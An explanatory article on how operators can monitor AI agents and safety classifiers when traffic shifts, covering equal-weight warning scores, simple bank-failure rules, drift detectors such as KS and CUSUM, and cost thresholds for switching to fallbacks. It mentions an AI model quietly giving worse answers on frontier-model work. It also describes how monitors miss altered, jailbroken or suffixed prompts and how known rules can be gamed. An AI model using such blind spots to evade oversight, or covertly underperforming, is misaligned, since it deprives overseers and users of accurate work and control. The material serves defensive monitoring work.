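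Most of the benefit comes from getting the signs of the weights right. Two weighted sums of the same cues tend to rise and fall together as long as all the weights are positive. If X and Y are uncorrelated and equally variable, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still have a correlation of 0.80, even though the weights are reversed. Weights that are somewhat wrong therefore reduce accuracy only a little, which Dawes calls a "flat maximum".

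The cues must be on the same scale before anyone adds them. Suppose a company watches three warning signs in its AI agents' transcripts. It standardises each figure by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. The standardised values are in brackets, and all the numbers are invented.

| | Average | Standard deviation | Transcript A | Transcript B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts at a blocked action | 2 | 2 | 6 (+2) | 2 (0) |
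| Outside websites contacted | 10 | 5 | 15 (+1) | 10 (0) |
| Minutes without a message from the user | 20 | 20 | 20 (0) | 60 (+2) |
| Sum of raw figures | | | 41 | 72 |
| Sum of standardised figures | | | 3 | 2 |

The raw sum ranks B first only because the values measured in minutes are larger numbers. Once the values are standardised, A ranks first. Calculating the averages and standard deviations requires data but no labels, so the company can recompute them from new traffic soon after a shift.

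Now suppose the three signs are uncorrelated and the best weights in the old regime were 3, 2 and 1. For two sets of weights a and b, the correlation between the resulting scores is

(a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃) / √((a₁² + a₂² + a₃²)(b₁² + b₂² + b₃²)).

The table uses this formula to compare the old fitted weights and equal weights with the best weights in each regime.

| Best weights | What has changed | Old fitted weights | Equal weights |
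|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | Nothing | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| 1, 2, 3 | Order of importance | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| 3, 2, −1 | Third sign now suggests safety | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| 1, 0, 0 | Only the first sign still matters | 0.80 | 0.58 |

Equal weights lose 7% of the achievable correlation in the old regime, and the same 7% when the order of importance reverses. They do badly when a sign changes direction, which could happen to the third sign if the company launched a feature for overnight jobs and long stretches without a user message became typical of routine work. The old weights do better in that case only because they give the third sign little weight. The old weights also do better when only the first sign is still predictive, but if only the third were, equal weights would do better, by 0.58 to 0.27.

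Equal weighting has other limits. The choice of weights matters more when cues are negatively correlated. The correlation between X + 2Y and 2X + Y is 0.80 when X and Y are uncorrelated, but falls to 0.50 when the correlation between X and Y is −0.5. Dawes also requires that a higher value of each cue point in the same direction whatever the values of the other cues. An agent that opens a customer database may be doing its job, and so may one that contacts an outside website, but an agent that does both could be leaking data. Adding the two cues can't give the combination a higher risk score than the total of their separate scores.

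Choosing the warning signs and their directions is therefore the part that needs expertise. Dawes describes a study in which doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings barely correlated with how long the patients lived, but a regression on the coded features did predict survival. People with long experience of an AI system might likewise choose good warning signs but combine them badly, which is a reason to have a program add them up.

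Critics objected that a correlation doesn't reflect how much harm each kind of error does. Dawes replied that most decisions involve picking the best few from a list, which requires only a good ranking. A team that can read 2,000 transcripts a day can work this way, since it can take the 2,000 with the highest scores and needs no threshold. But it will still read only 2,000 on a day when harmful traffic has risen tenfold. The objection is stronger for a monitor that blocks conversations automatically, because equal weights don't determine where the operator should set the threshold.

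### Simple ratios and short trees for bank failure

A rule that uses a single variable is sometimes enough. Dawes mentions a study in which 43 loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time on average, fitted linear models about 78%, and the ratio of assets to liabilities alone 80%.

Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2021), in *Taking uncertainty seriously*, tested simple ratios on a real regime shift, the 2007–2009 financial crisis. Their data cover 116 banks in 25 countries, each with more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006. They count 42 of the banks as having failed, including some that governments rescued. For each of 11 indicators, they found the cut-off that maximised the share of failing banks flagged minus the share of surviving banks flagged.

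The leverage ratio, a bank's core capital divided by its total assets, was among the three best indicators. With a cut-off of 4.15%, it achieved a difference of 39 percentage points. The risk-weighted ratio, which divides the same capital by a total in which supposedly safer assets count for less, achieved about 22 points. It uses more information, but the risk weights seem to have made the indicator worse for this crisis.

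Aikman and colleagues also built a fast-and-frugal tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions in which each answer can settle the matter:

1. If the leverage ratio is below 4.1%, flag the bank.
2. If not, and its stock-market value is below 16.8% of its risk-weighted assets, flag it.
3. If not, and it has borrowed less than about $177 billion from financial markets and institutions, pass it.
4. Otherwise, flag it if its retail loans exceed 1.4 times its retail deposits, and pass it if they don't.

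UBS, which later needed a Swiss government rescue, had a leverage ratio of 1.7%, so the tree flags it at the first question. A regression might have let its good figures on the second and fourth questions offset the bad one. Wachovia reached the fourth question and was not flagged, although its large holdings of subprime mortgages soon helped bring it down. None of the four questions covers subprime mortgages.

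| | Failing banks flagged | Surviving banks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage ratio alone | 74% | 35% |
| Four-question tree | 82% | 50% |
| Tree without the third question | 87% | 63% |

The full tree catches about three more failing banks than the leverage ratio alone, but it also wrongly flags about 11 more survivors. It is the better choice only if missing a failure does more than about three times as much harm as a false alarm.

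Those figures come from the same banks used to set the cut-offs. In a fairer test, Aikman and colleagues repeatedly fitted trees and logistic regressions to a random 70% of the banks and tested them on the rest. The two methods did about equally well. The regression did better than the automatically built tree when both could use the amount each bank borrowed from markets, and the tree tended to do better when neither could.

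This is good evidence that a short tree can match a regression, but much weaker evidence that either would still work after a shift. The tree's cut-offs came from the crisis it was tested on, so it is a fitted system with four parameters. Gigerenzer, who co-authored the study, argues in his slides *Psychological AI* that rules should be tested on a different population, because a random split of one dataset isn't enough. The study doesn't include such a test, since all its banks went through the same crisis.

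A simulation in the same study covers more regimes. Aikman and colleagues generated artificial histories of a loan portfolio from corporate bond default rates between 1920 and 2011, a period with long calm stretches and several bursts of defaults. They compared three ways of deciding how much capital a bank must hold: a flat 8% of all corporate loans, a fixed percentage for each credit rating, and a model that estimated default probabilities from the previous five years.

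The model was meant to set capital high enough that losses would exceed it only once in a thousand years, but they exceeded it about once in a hundred. Losses never exceeded the capital required by either simple rule. After a few calm years, the last crisis no longer affected the model's estimates, and its capital requirement fell. The model also required only two-thirds as much capital on average as the simple rules, so they might have done better just because they required more. To check, Aikman and colleagues scaled down the rating-based rule until it required the same average capital as the model, and it still did better.

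The result reversed for the riskiest loans. Losses on them exceeded capital in 6% of years under the model, 19% under the rating-based rule and 30% under the flat one. A fixed percentage that suits ordinary loans is far too low for loans that often default, and the model at least took their default rate into account.

The best arrangement for most loans combined the model with a simple rule. Aikman and colleagues kept the model but didn't let its estimate of default risk fall below half the long-run average. For all but the riskiest loans, losses then never exceeded capital, and the bank generally needed less capital than under the simple rules alone. A guard model could have a similar floor. For example, an agent's attempt to switch off its own logging would go to a reviewer however low the guard model scored it.

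### When people adapt to the rule

The leverage ratio counts a government bond and a risky loan equally. A bank near the limit that knows its regulator watches this ratio can therefore replace bonds with risky loans, raising its expected profit without worsening its ratio. Aikman and colleagues left such responses out of their simulation, and warn that relying on one indicator could create these opportunities.

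In their data, the leverage ratio predicted failure less well among US banks, which already had to meet a leverage rule before the crisis. Perhaps those banks had moved their risks to where the rule didn't count them, or perhaps the rule had worked, leaving fewer banks whose leverage could bring them down. The data can't separate these explanations, but in both cases a ratio that predicts well before it becomes a rule may predict less well afterwards.

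Banks seem not to have made the feared swap into riskier assets when regulators later introduced leverage requirements, according to *The leverage ratio* (Smith, 2020). Regulators also kept the risk-weighted requirements, which limits what a bank can gain from the swap. People attacking a guard model face fewer constraints than a bank, because they can try a thousand wordings in an afternoon and don't have to publish accounts. A rule that attackers know therefore needs either a second rule that covers its gaps or some randomness.

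### Candidate rules

The table lists rules an operator might choose. Most entries come from reasoning about how the rules work, because hardly anyone has tested the rules against fitted systems on the same shifted data.

| Fallback for | Rule | What it gives up | How it can still break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Equal-weight sum of warning signs | Knowledge of which signs matter most | A sign changes direction |
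| Monitor | Allowlist of actions | Quick approval of new, harmless work | Harm through permitted actions, or too many flags to read |
| Monitor | Fixed limit, such as twenty emails an hour | Legitimate heavy use | Attackers spread the harm over many accounts |
| Monitor | Keyword list | All context | New languages, spellings and code words |
| Monitor | Random review | Nearly all rare harm | Reviewers misjudge unfamiliar cases |
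| Monitor | Halt | The whole service | Nobody can stay halted for long |
| Reward model | Exact answer check | Open-ended tasks, and right answers in an unexpected form | The model learns to pass the check without solving the task |
| Reward model | Equal-weight average of several reward models | Knowledge of which one is best | They share an error |
| Reward model | Pause training | Progress | The model keeps what it has already learned |
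| Anomaly detector | Fixed limit on cost or load | Warning of smaller changes | Normal use grows past the limit |
| Anomaly detector | Comparison with yesterday's figure | Slow changes, and lasting faults after the first day | One odd day causes two alarms |

Keyword lists and rules based on length deserve particular suspicion because they can go stale even though they look as if they can't. For example, a rule that flags any conversation longer than fifty pages works until a product update lets users attach whole documents, and then it flags many of the office workers who use the product.

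An operator can choose different rules for different stakes. They might halt an AI agent that has access to a payment system, but use an equal-weight sum and some random review for a chatbot that helps with essays.

### Routing and halting in practice

Two AI companies already run fallbacks on a large scale, although neither introduced them as a test of untuned rules. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that look for requests related to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When a classifier flags a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead, and the user sees a notice.

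Anthropic set the classifiers to flag broadly and said that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. Most requests about biology and chemistry went to the weaker model. Even so, more than 95% of sessions in the early data involved no fallback. Broad flagging does less harm when flagged requests are routed to another model, because a user with a harmless question still gets a competent answer. But it still has drawbacks. When Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 with a new classifier, it acknowledged that the classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and on its help page it tells people working in cybersecurity to expect high fallback rates.

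Fitted classifiers trigger the fallback, so if a shift brings attacks that they miss, Fable 5 answers them as usual. An untuned rule would send every request to the weaker model until someone had checked the classifiers, but this would burden users much more.

Anthropic's experience is also relevant to whether a rule should be kept secret. Silicon Canals reported that Fable 5's technical documentation disclosed a hidden fallback: when the model detected work on developing frontier language models, it would make its answers less useful without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers objected that hidden changes could distort their evaluations of the model. WinBuzzer (2026) reported that Anthropic apologised and switched to a visible fallback, which may be easier to probe for weaknesses and may produce more false positives.

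OpenAI relies on halting. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes safeguards from training through to public release. One system behind these safeguards is a central switch for the company's research computers. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the switch stops a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the switch goes down, model output also stops, so a fault in the switch does not leave models running unsupervised.

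The 35 seconds begin only when someone has decided to stop the job. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes how activation probes first check every token the model produces and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated reviewers. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. This process could therefore take about an hour, and it can't begin if the probes miss the problem.

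The instruction to pause unless someone can show that the alert is false is a simple rule that errs on the side of caution. It sets in advance what happens when the evidence is unclear, as it usually is after a shift. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, describes a rule that leaves even less to judgement, under which a training job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. This rule doesn't depend on what past misbehaviour looked like, so it should work better than a learned score when a model misbehaves in a new way, provided the monitoring can still detect the connection.

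## Detecting the shift without labels

A fallback chosen in advance is useful only if the operator can tell when to start it. Labels would show that a shift had happened, but they arrive too late. Before they arrive, the operator can watch the monitor's scores, note events that might cause a shift, compare the monitor with another system, look for faulty outputs, and have people read a few transcripts.

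There is little evidence on how well these methods work in practice. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources. Of the 78 that presented a monitoring method or tool, 45 did not formally evaluate it and only nine evaluated it in live production.

### Comparing recent scores with old ones

A guard model gives every transcript a score, so an obvious check is whether recent scores resemble earlier ones. Leong tested a standard way of doing this for safety classifiers, the sliding-window Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) detector:

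1. Collect scores while the classifier is working normally, and freeze them as a reference. Leong's main experiment used the first 100 or 200 scores in each stream.
2. Keep a window of the same number of recent scores. Each new score replaces the oldest.
3. For every possible score x, calculate the share of reference scores at or below x, F_ref(x), and the share of window scores at or below x, F_win(x). These are the two cumulative distributions.
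4. Find the largest gap between them, D = max |F_win(x) − F_ref(x)|.
5. Raise an alarm if D exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the reference scores are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.40, and the window contains 0.02, 0.06, 0.10, 0.45 and 0.60. Four of the five reference scores are at or below 0.05, but only one of the five window scores is. The gap between these fractions is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. No other cutoff gives a larger gap, so D = 0.6.

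The detector recalculates D after every item, and each check can produce a large gap by chance, so the threshold has to allow for the number of checks. Leong ran 50 streams without a shift, recorded the largest D in each, and set the threshold at the 97th percentile of those maxima. With only 50 streams, this percentile depends on a few extreme values, so it is noisy.

Not accounting for the repeated checks is worse. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) tested what the paper describes as the usual industry practice, running a significance test at the 5% level on a rolling window after every new observation. This method raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed.

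### How quickly the KS detector raised an alarm

Leong tested four safety classifiers: DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, with 86 million parameters each, and the guard models Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, with 8 and 9 billion. Each stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from one of five shifted sets, most of them harmful. Running every combination with 20 random seeds and two window sizes made 800 runs.

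A run counted as a detection only if the alarm came after the shift began and a paired stream without a shift stayed quiet. By this standard, the detector succeeded in 694 runs, or 86.8%. It eventually raised an alarm on every shifted stream, so the other 106 runs failed because of false alarms. The average delay was 39.7 items with a window of 100 and 45.6 with a window of 200. The table gives average delays over both window sizes.

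| | DeBERTa | Text-Moderation | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | 28.4 | 34.6 | 69.6 | 85.6 |
| Singlish (Singaporean English) | 32.2 | 33.2 | 93.9 | 83.3 |
| Long harmless wrappers | 24.5 | 29.6 | 47.2 | 43.9 |
| Known jailbreaks | 23.5 | 24.8 | 42.4 | 27.6 |
| Optimised suffixes | 36.5 | 25.3 | 27.9 | 27.7 |

The delay depended on the combination of classifier and shift, so an operator can't assume that results for one monitor apply to another. The row for long wrappers also needs careful interpretation, because the software kept only the first 1,000 characters of each text. Leong had placed harmful passages inside long harmless texts, so in two thirds of the examples the classifier received no harmful text.

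Leong warns that the experiment measures detection of a constructed change in scores, not of a loss of accuracy. The streams switched in one step from entirely harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. A classifier that recognises the new prompts as harmful will score them much higher, so a fast alarm may mean that the classifier is working well.

The detector can also miss a shift that makes a classifier fail. In a smaller test, Leong used 22 harmful prompts altered so that DeBERTa would score them as safe. When the detector watched DeBERTa's scores, it missed the shift in 38 of 40 runs. When it watched Llama Guard's scores, which mostly rose, it raised an alarm in 14. Even the better result was poor because 22 prompts are few for a window of 100 or 200, but the detector did worse on the classifier that was failing.

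False alarms would also be a problem at scale. On control streams of 500 harmless prompts, the false alarm rate ranged from 2.0% for Text-Moderation to 9.5% for DeBERTa. A guard model that screens 100,000 transcripts a day screens the equivalent of 200 such streams, so the same rates would produce roughly 4 to 19 false alarms a day. The operator would need to set the threshold on much longer streams.

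Those controls all came from one dataset, and real traffic is more varied. When Leong mixed harmless prompts from five sources, including code and creative writing, DeBERTa's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the threshold on a sample of representative traffic lowered it to 2.6%. The sample must predate the shift, because a threshold set on shifted traffic would make the shift look normal.

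### Adding up the evidence with CUSUM

The KS detector discards each score once it leaves the window, so a small, lasting change may never produce a large enough gap. The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, adds up weak evidence over time. Flynn and Yoo (2019), in *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm*, set out the standard version. Let f₀(x) be the probability density of a score x before the shift and f₁(x) its density afterwards. The running total Z starts at zero, and each new score xₙ updates it:

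Zₙ = max(0, Zₙ₋₁ + ln(f₁(xₙ) / f₀(xₙ))).

The logarithm is positive if the score is more likely after the shift than before it, and negative if less likely. An alarm sounds when Z reaches a threshold h.

Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution and the shift raises their mean by one standard deviation. A score x standard deviations above the old mean then adds x − 0.5 to Z. Scores of −0.5, 0.2, 1.4, 0.9 and 2.1 add −1.0, −0.3, 0.9, 0.4 and 1.6, so Z goes 0, 0, 0.9, 1.3, 2.9. Without the reset at zero, a long quiet period would build up a large negative total, which later evidence would have to cancel before it could trigger an alarm.

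After the shift, each score adds K to the total on average, where K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the old one. If the mean shifts by d standard deviations, K = d²/2. With an alarm threshold of h, the mean time to a false alarm is at least e^h, and the delay in detecting the shift is about h/K. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the theory to a language model's output token by token, explains the delay as the number of items needed to collect h units of evidence at K units per item.

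To average at most one false alarm per 100,000 items, h must be ln(100,000), or about 11.5. The last column adds a correction from Flynn and Yoo to give an upper limit on the average delay, even if the shift comes at the worst moment.

| Shift in the mean | K | Approximate delay (items) | Upper limit (items) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 standard deviations | 0.125 | 92 | 104 |
| 1 standard deviation | 0.5 | 23 | 27 |
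| 2 standard deviations | 2 | 6 | 8 |

Halving the size of the shift quadruples the detection delay, but making false alarms ten times rarer adds only 20%. Looking for a signal that changes more under the shift is therefore usually a better way to shorten the delay than accepting more false alarms.

CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case delay for a given false alarm rate, but only if the operator knows the distributions before and after the shift. Nobody knows the second, f₁, in advance. If the operator designs the detector for a shift of one standard deviation and the real shift is half that, the average increment is zero, so evidence doesn't build up. A detector designed for rising scores also fails to respond when they fall, so the operator would need a second one. Flynn and Yoo propose a version that compares new data with stored old data and needs to know only a minimum size for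 the change. In their example, the variance quadruples at item 200. Standard CUSUM raises the alarm at item 212 and their version at item 225.

Leong compared CUSUM with the KS detector in a simulation where only part of the traffic shifted. For an 80% chance of detecting the change, the KS detector needed 20% of the traffic to shift. CUSUM needed only 4%, though detection then took about 930 items. With 12% shifted, CUSUM took 88 items, while the KS detector took 1,421 and found the shift in only 55% of streams. However, the scores were artificial, and the detectors started at the moment of the shift. On mixed harmless traffic, CUSUM's false alarm rate was 100% of streams in one run but only 6.6% in another run of nominally the same experiment. Leong did not resolve the difference.

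In the running example, the shift moves 45 of 100,000 daily transcripts from flagged to unflagged, which changes the cumulative distribution at the flagging threshold by 0.00045. Even if the score of every harmful transcript changed completely, the distribution could move by no more than 0.001. In two of Leong's set-ups, D had to exceed 0.187 or 0.292 to raise an alarm. Distinguishing a gap of 0.00045 from chance would require a window of roughly ten million transcripts, or a hundred days of traffic.

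CUSUM works much better on the daily number of flagged transcripts. The drop of 45 is about 1.4 standard deviations, so K is about 1 per day. Setting h to 5.9 keeps false alarms at least a year apart on average, and the alarm comes after about six days. By then the guard model has missed about 270 more harmful transcripts than it would have before the shift. But this works only if everything else stays constant. A quiet weekend could cause a false alarm, and a tiny rise in the false positive rate would still hide the drop.

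### Harm without a change in scores, and the reverse

The survey *One or Two Things We Know about Concept Drift* (2023) distinguishes "virtual drift", in which the inputs change, from "real drift", in which the correct label for a given input changes. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) points out that detectors that monitor only the inputs can't find real drift if the inputs stay the same. Monitoring the classifier's scores doesn't help either, because a fixed classifier gives the same input the same score. The EU ban on non-consensual intimate images could have caused real drift of this kind.

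The monitor can also score a new kind of harm as safe. The guard model that Feng and colleagues tested flagged none of the conversations containing insecure code, so a surge of them would not have increased the number of flags. Even when a failure changes the scores, it may affect too few transcripts to notice, as in the running example.

Harmless changes can have a much larger effect on the scores. The scores may change when students start using a chatbot for creative writing, when a company launches it in a new country, or when people send fewer harmful requests. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues that a warning system should ignore such shifts and respond only to a real loss of performance. Its method can do this because it uses labels, although they may arrive late or in batches.

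The proof by Garg and colleagues implies that a better statistic cannot remove this problem, so the operator needs information beyond the scores.

### Known events and fixed test cases

The operator often knows about a likely cause of a shift before any data arrive. A new model version, a new product feature or a change in the law has a date, so the operator can start a check then, without waiting for statistical evidence of a shift. New model versions are a particular concern for probes and other classifiers that read a model's internal representations. Sahoo and colleagues found that adding a little noise to the embeddings had little effect on a classifier, but roughly doubling the noise reduced its performance to chance. At that point, the classifier was more than 80% confident in 72% of its errors. They recommend retraining safety classifiers after every model update.

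Some updates may not need this much caution, since Duan found that quantization rarely harmed probes. But checking the probe after a model update takes little work, because the labels on the old conversations are still correct. The operator can run those conversations through the new model and see whether the probe still classifies them correctly.

A company that uses another company's language model as a monitor may not know when the supplier updates the model. Li addresses this with "anchors", a fixed set of examples with human labels that the monitor rescores at regular intervals. The examples and labels never change, so a change in the average gap between the monitor's scores and the human labels must come from the monitor.

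Li uses a betting test to decide when the gap has changed. An imaginary gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets, at each rescoring, that the gap has changed. If it hasn't, the bets are fair, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, however often someone checks. With repeated significance tests, by contrast, each extra check raises the chance of a false alarm. In experiments, Li used the anchors to detect a silent switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs, and to correctly identify a stricter scoring prompt as the cause of a change in 110 of 120 runs.

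Anchors can't reveal a change in the traffic because they all come from the old regime. A guard model may score every anchor as before while missing most of the harm in new conversations.

### Disagreement between systems

Two systems that learned the same task often agree on familiar cases and disagree on unfamiliar ones. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a method that uses this disagreement to look for harmful shifts. D3M trains a classifier whose last layer is a probability distribution, from which it can draw many slightly different versions of the classifier. For each batch of inputs, it finds the version that contradicts the classifier's usual predictions most often. It raises an alarm if that version's disagreement rate is unusually high compared with the rates for batches of old data.

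CIFAR-10.1 is a set of photographs that closely resembles an older set, but classifiers are less accurate on it. With batches of 50 of these photographs, D3M raised an alarm 74% of the time. A test that compared the classifier's outputs with earlier ones did so 12% of the time, barely more than the allowed false alarm rate of 10%. On hospital records, D3M raised few alarms over several years in which the classifier's accuracy hardly changed, but it responded when a change in the patients' ages made the classifier less accurate.

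D3M was unreliable with small batches. On heart disease data with 20 patients per batch, it detected the shift 25% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points between runs. All its versions also share the same earlier layers. If those layers don't capture the feature that matters after a shift, the versions may all give the same wrong answer.

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) replaces the classifier's true errors with estimated ones and calibrates the alarm threshold to allow for mistakes in the estimates. The method worked across several kinds of shift, but it depends on the estimates remaining informative in the new regime.

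### Reading a few transcripts

Even a few true labels add information that unlabelled data lack. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines, at each step, one item that has a true label with 15 that another model labels. It uses the true labels to estimate the other model's bias and subtracts that bias, so the result is correct on average even if that model is poor.

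In one test, a language model answered questions that became much harder at step 200. Its average error rate passed the permitted limit at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, and a method using only the true labels raised one at about step 530, so the extra labels helped only a little. Both were slow partly because they track the average error since monitoring began, which includes the good results from before the shift. A method without any true labels did worse in another test, on images, where it never raised an alarm.

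Random sampling is much less useful when harm is rare. In the running example, a team that reads 200 unflagged transcripts a day will find a harmful one about once a week after the shift.

Reviewers who read only the guard model's flags can't tell whether the model is missing more harmful transcripts or harmful traffic has fallen. The team can learn more by reading transcripts on which the guard model and the simple rule disagree. Suppose the rule runs alongside the guard model, catches 55% of the harmful transcripts that the model misses, and flags about 3,000 transcripts a day that the model passes. After the shift, about one in 84 of these is harmful, but only about one in 610 would be if the guard model were still working and harmful traffic had fallen to 44 transcripts a day.

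In a sample of 500 disagreements, the team can expect to find about six harmful transcripts if the guard model has failed, and fewer than one if harmful traffic has fallen. Treating three or more as a sign of failure would give the right answer about 94% of the time in either case. A random sample of unflagged transcripts would have to be many times larger to be as reliable. The method works less well if the two systems miss the same transcripts, and it can't find harm that neither one flags.

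### Empty answers

Some failures leave direct evidence, but software can hide it. A reasoning model writes hidden reasoning before its answer, and both count towards a token limit. If the reasoning uses up the limit, the model returns an empty answer. Leong asked three reasoning models, o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to rate the safety of 100 prompts. With a limit of 16 tokens, none returned a valid score. With a limit of 500, they returned 100, 100 and 99 valid scores respectively, and separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly.

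The software in Leong's initial tests scored an empty answer as 1, meaning unsafe, so some reasoning models appeared to flag every prompt. A default of 0 would have passed every prompt instead, and a KS detector might not reveal that fault, because most scores in ordinary traffic are already close to 0.

A token limit that works in testing can become too low after a shift. For o3, half the answers to simple harmless prompts were valid at a limit of 46 tokens, but harmful prompts with an added suffix needed 117 to reach the same rate. The harmful prompts were also longer, so Leong could not say which difference mattered. *The Copy Ceiling* (2026) reports that longer or noisier prompts lead to longer reasoning. In its experiments, which were unrelated to safety, 42 of 234 first attempts returned empty answers. It recommends counting empty answers separately, because accuracy measured only on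 completed answers leaves them out.

With most of the signals above, the operator has to decide how much evidence justifies a switch. But when the monitor returns an empty answer, it has given no verdict on that transcript, so the software can immediately send the transcript to the simple rule or a reviewer, whether or not the regime has shifted.

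## Deciding how sure to be before switching

An alarm or a few harmful transcripts may suggest that a guard model has stopped working, but they rarely prove it. While the operator waits for more evidence, harmful transcripts may be getting through. But if the operator switches at every hint, reviewers spend their days reading harmless conversations. How sure the operator should be depends on how bad each mistake would be. In the running example, the operator needs to be 78% sure before replacing the guard model with the simple rule, but only 26% sure before adding the rule to it.

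### The threshold

Let a be the extra daily cost of a fallback when no harmful shift has happened, and b the daily saving when one has. If the probability of a harmful shift is p, falling back saves pb a day on average and costs (1 − p)a. It is worthwhile if pb is greater than (1 − p)a, which means

p > a/(a + b).

Medical researchers derived the same kind of threshold for deciding whether to treat a patient before the diagnosis is certain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives it as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who doesn't. With a for H and b for B, the two formulas are the same.

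Both a and b are differences between two losses. In an example, *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* assigns a loss of 95 to an undetected disease, 15 to a detected and treated one, 5 to an unneeded intervention, and 0 to correctly doing nothing. The benefit of intervening is therefore 95 − 15 = 80, the harm of an unneeded intervention is 5 − 0 = 5, and the threshold is 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%.

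In the running example, the guard model before the shift flags 1,079 transcripts, which cost 1 each to review, and misses 20 harmful ones at 200 each, so its daily cost is 5,079. The table gives the other costs. The last row assumes that the two systems together catch 88% of harmful transcripts before the shift and 68% after it, and flag 3.9% of harmless ones. (If their misses were independent, they would catch 91% and 71%, so this allows for some overlap.)

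| Daily cost | No shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 5,079 | 14,034 |
| Simple rule alone | 12,052 | 12,052 |
| Both, and either may flag | 6,384 | 10,364 |

Replacing the guard model costs an extra 6,973 a day if nothing has shifted and saves 1,982 a day if something has, so it lowers the expected cost only when the probability of a shift is above 6,973/8,955, or 78%. Adding the rule costs 1,305 a day if nothing has shifted and saves 3,670 if something has, so the threshold is 1,305/4,975, or 26%.

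*Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) explains how to read such a threshold. A man whose threshold for having a biopsy is a 20% risk of prostate cancer considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, because the odds at 20% are one to four. By the same reasoning, an operator who adds the rule at 26% considers failing to add it when needed 2.8 times as bad as adding it needlessly. If that ratio seems wrong, some of the losses used to set the threshold are wrong too.

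The calculation treats a harmful shift as a single event that lowers recall to 35%, but real shifts vary in size. This variation is easy to handle when deciding whether to replace the guard model. The model's daily cost falls by the same amount for each harmful transcript it catches, so only its expected recall matters. Replacing it is worthwhile if that is below 45%. This threshold is lower than the simple rule's own recall of 55% because the rule raises three times as many false alarms. If a shift lowers the guard model's recall from 80% to 60%, replacing it would therefore make matters even worse.

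Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against counting an outcome twice, once in the probability and again in the benefit. Here, b must be the saving on a day when the shift has happened. The average saving over all days already accounts for the chance that nothing is wrong, so using it sets the threshold too high.

Switching may also have a one-off cost S, such as retraining reviewers. If the change will last D days, the threshold becomes (a + S/D)/(a + b). If S is 5,000, adding the rule for ten days requires 36% confidence, and adding it for two days requires 76%. If developers expect to refit the guard model by the end of the week, it may be better not to add the rule.

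### Replacing and adding

In this example, the operator should keep the guard model and add the rule to it whenever possible, rather than replace the model with the rule. Adding the rule leads to a lower total of review work and harm whether or not the shift has happened. Even after the shift, the guard model catches 13 harmful transcripts a day that the rule misses. Finding them takes 912 extra reviews but avoids 2,600 in harm.

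Replacement makes more sense when the shift also makes the fitted system raise many more false alarms. Here, the guard model currently adds 899 false alarms a day to those the rule raises. If that figure rose above about 2,600, switching the guard model off would be better. The anomaly detector that flagged nearly all harmless Swahili conversations would exceed this limit if just 3% of the traffic were in Swahili. Replacement is also better when the fitted system can overrule the simple one, as with the learned verifier that accepted the brackets an exact check had rejected.

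Adding a second system helps when it catches what the first one misses. Leong tested this on 49 prompts altered so that the DeBERTa classifier scored them as safe. Llama Guard flagged 37 of them and Text-Moderation flagged 46. This is encouraging but indirect evidence for adding an untuned rule, because both of these systems are fitted classifiers and the alterations targeted only DeBERTa.

The costs in the table also assume that reviewers read every flagged transcript. Suppose they can read only 2,000 a day and choose them at random. Before the shift, they would find 80 harmful transcripts with the guard model alone but only 44 after adding the rule, because they would spend time on the rule's false alarms instead of the guard model's better flags. After the shift, they would find 35 with the guard model alone and 34 with both. If they read all the guard model's flags first and spend the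 remaining time on the rule's, they find about 83 before the shift and 46 after it. The order in which reviewers read flags can therefore matter more than the decision to add the rule.

### If a missed harm costs more

The figure of 200 for a missed harmful transcript is invented, and a real company would struggle to agree on one. The table shows how the thresholds depend on this figure.

| Cost of a missed harmful transcript | Confidence needed to replace | Confidence needed to add |
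|---|---|---|
| 100 | Never worthwhile | 85% |
| 200 | 78% | 26% |
| 300 | 70% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 60% | None |

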